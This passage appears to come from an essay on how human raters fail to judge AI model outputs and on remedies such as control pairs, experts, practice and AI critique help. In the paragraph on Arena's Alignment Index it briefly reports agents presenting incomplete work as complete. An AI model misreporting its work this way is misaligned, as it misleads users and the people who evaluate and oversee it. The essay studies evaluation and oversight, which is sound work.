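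Harder questions are the wrong remedy for the tax company. They may widen the difference in quality, but they also make the answers harder to judge, and the company's crowd already misses the errors. Control pairs at each level of difficulty would show how difficult the questions can get before the crowd can no longer judge the answers.

#### Longer tasks and their outcomes

People who can't judge an explanation may still notice whether a finished website works. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 AI agents doing computer tasks. The main influence on the votes was whether the agent had done the task correctly.

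Arena ranks agents by comparing their average outcomes across sessions, without pairwise votes. It assigns each session to a randomly chosen model, and the user works with that model alone, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Because the assignment is random, differences in average outcomes should come from the models and not from their users or tasks. Arena calls this method causal tracing. It recorded 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch in June 2026.

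Since November, the score has been the plain average of four signals, which Arena defines as follows:

- Task completion is how often users confirm that the task is done.
- Praise versus complaint compares the user's positive and negative remarks during a task.
- Steerability is how often the model's next response is satisfactory after a user corrects it.
- Bash reliability is how few attempts the model needs to recover after its own mistake makes a command fail.

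This ranking separated Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Opus 5.5 when text votes could not. But three of its four signals depend on the user's reaction. If an agent builds a tax spreadsheet with the wrong threshold, a user who doesn't know the threshold will probably approve it. The fourth signal, bash reliability, doesn't depend on the user, but it measures how well a model recovers from its errors, and the final result can still be wrong.

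Users also can't complain about failures they haven't noticed, and Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. Its separate Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026 with data from 90,000 sessions, now counts such cases. The random assignment isn't perfect either, because the site may switch to another model when a response is likely to break the session.

The remedy works best when the outcome can be tested. A tax company could give both models last year's accounts and compare the results with the returns the tax office accepted. Arena similarly has agents judge applications by using them. It used their verdicts as the only reward in training and reports a gain of 50 Arena points, so at least for applications, training a model on what works can also lead to results that people prefer.

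#### Experts, practice and more time

Expert raters are the most direct remedy for a rater limit, as long as they pass control pairs themselves. Training the existing raters can also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. Each judgement was then worth 1.7 times as much by the (2p − 1)² rule. Some of the gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

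Extra time is a less reliable remedy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate. Time helps a rater who skims, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge, such as knowledge of tax law. A search engine might, so tools and time are worth testing separately on the control pairs.

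#### AI help for raters

AI critiques can point raters to errors they would have missed. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The other contractors who then reviewed the programs had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did.

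Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called "flawless". But the experiment measured the quality of the reviews, not whether critiques helped raters pick the better of two answers more often.

Later studies tested people's verdicts directly, and the results were less encouraging. Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output on 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was low. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than unaided raters when the checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better still when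 it was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The researchers then used the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and the majority verdict of human raters on the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The two-point gain from the evidence probably overstates its benefit, because the raters who saw it could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised, unaided raters. By then the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

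Shi and colleagues found a more serious problem in a larger study, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning and the safety of AI behaviour. The study tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The figures below are for the most common answer among three raters.

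| Help | Accuracy on all questions | When the AI was wrong | 
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller parts from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with one method of help and 84.9% with the other. Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't set up these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help, but the fall is still large.

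On 12.7% of the questions, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Shi and colleagues see this as a large opportunity for combining the two. I would read that figure more cautiously, because someone who guesses on a two-choice question is right half of the time when the AI is wrong. Some of the 12.7% must be luck, and no system can predict which guesses will be lucky. That may be one reason their methods for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's did slightly worse, on average, than using the better of the two. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone.

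In an arena, help can make raters' votes look more reliable even when it makes them less accurate. If five raters read the same mistaken critique, they are more likely to agree with each other and less likely to call a tie. Raters should therefore vote both before and after seeing the helper's evidence, and the analyst should keep both votes. The control pairs should include errors that the helper misses. The helper shouldn't be one of the models being compared, since AI judges tend to favour their own answers.

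### What to log each quarter

A company that compares models regularly can catch the loss early by recording the same few things every quarter:

- accuracy on frozen control pairs, with subtle and absurd errors kept apart;
- accuracy on new control pairs made from current models' answers;
- agreement between raters, and of raters with themselves, on a fresh overlap sample;
- the weight of length and of measured accuracy in the votes;
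- plain ties and "both are bad" votes for pairs of models that haven't changed;
- the gap between crowd and expert verdicts on the same answers;
- median time per vote, and any change in the prompts, buttons, recruitment or AI help.

The new control pairs are the most likely to give an early warning. If accuracy on them falls from 65% by two points a quarter, it would take about six quarters to show the trend reliably with 500 independent votes a quarter, or four quarters with 2,000.

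The company should also decide in advance when to switch to experts. For example, if an accountant's vote costs 15 times as much as a crowd vote and accountants are right 82% of the time, switching saves money once the crowd's accuracy drops below about 58%.
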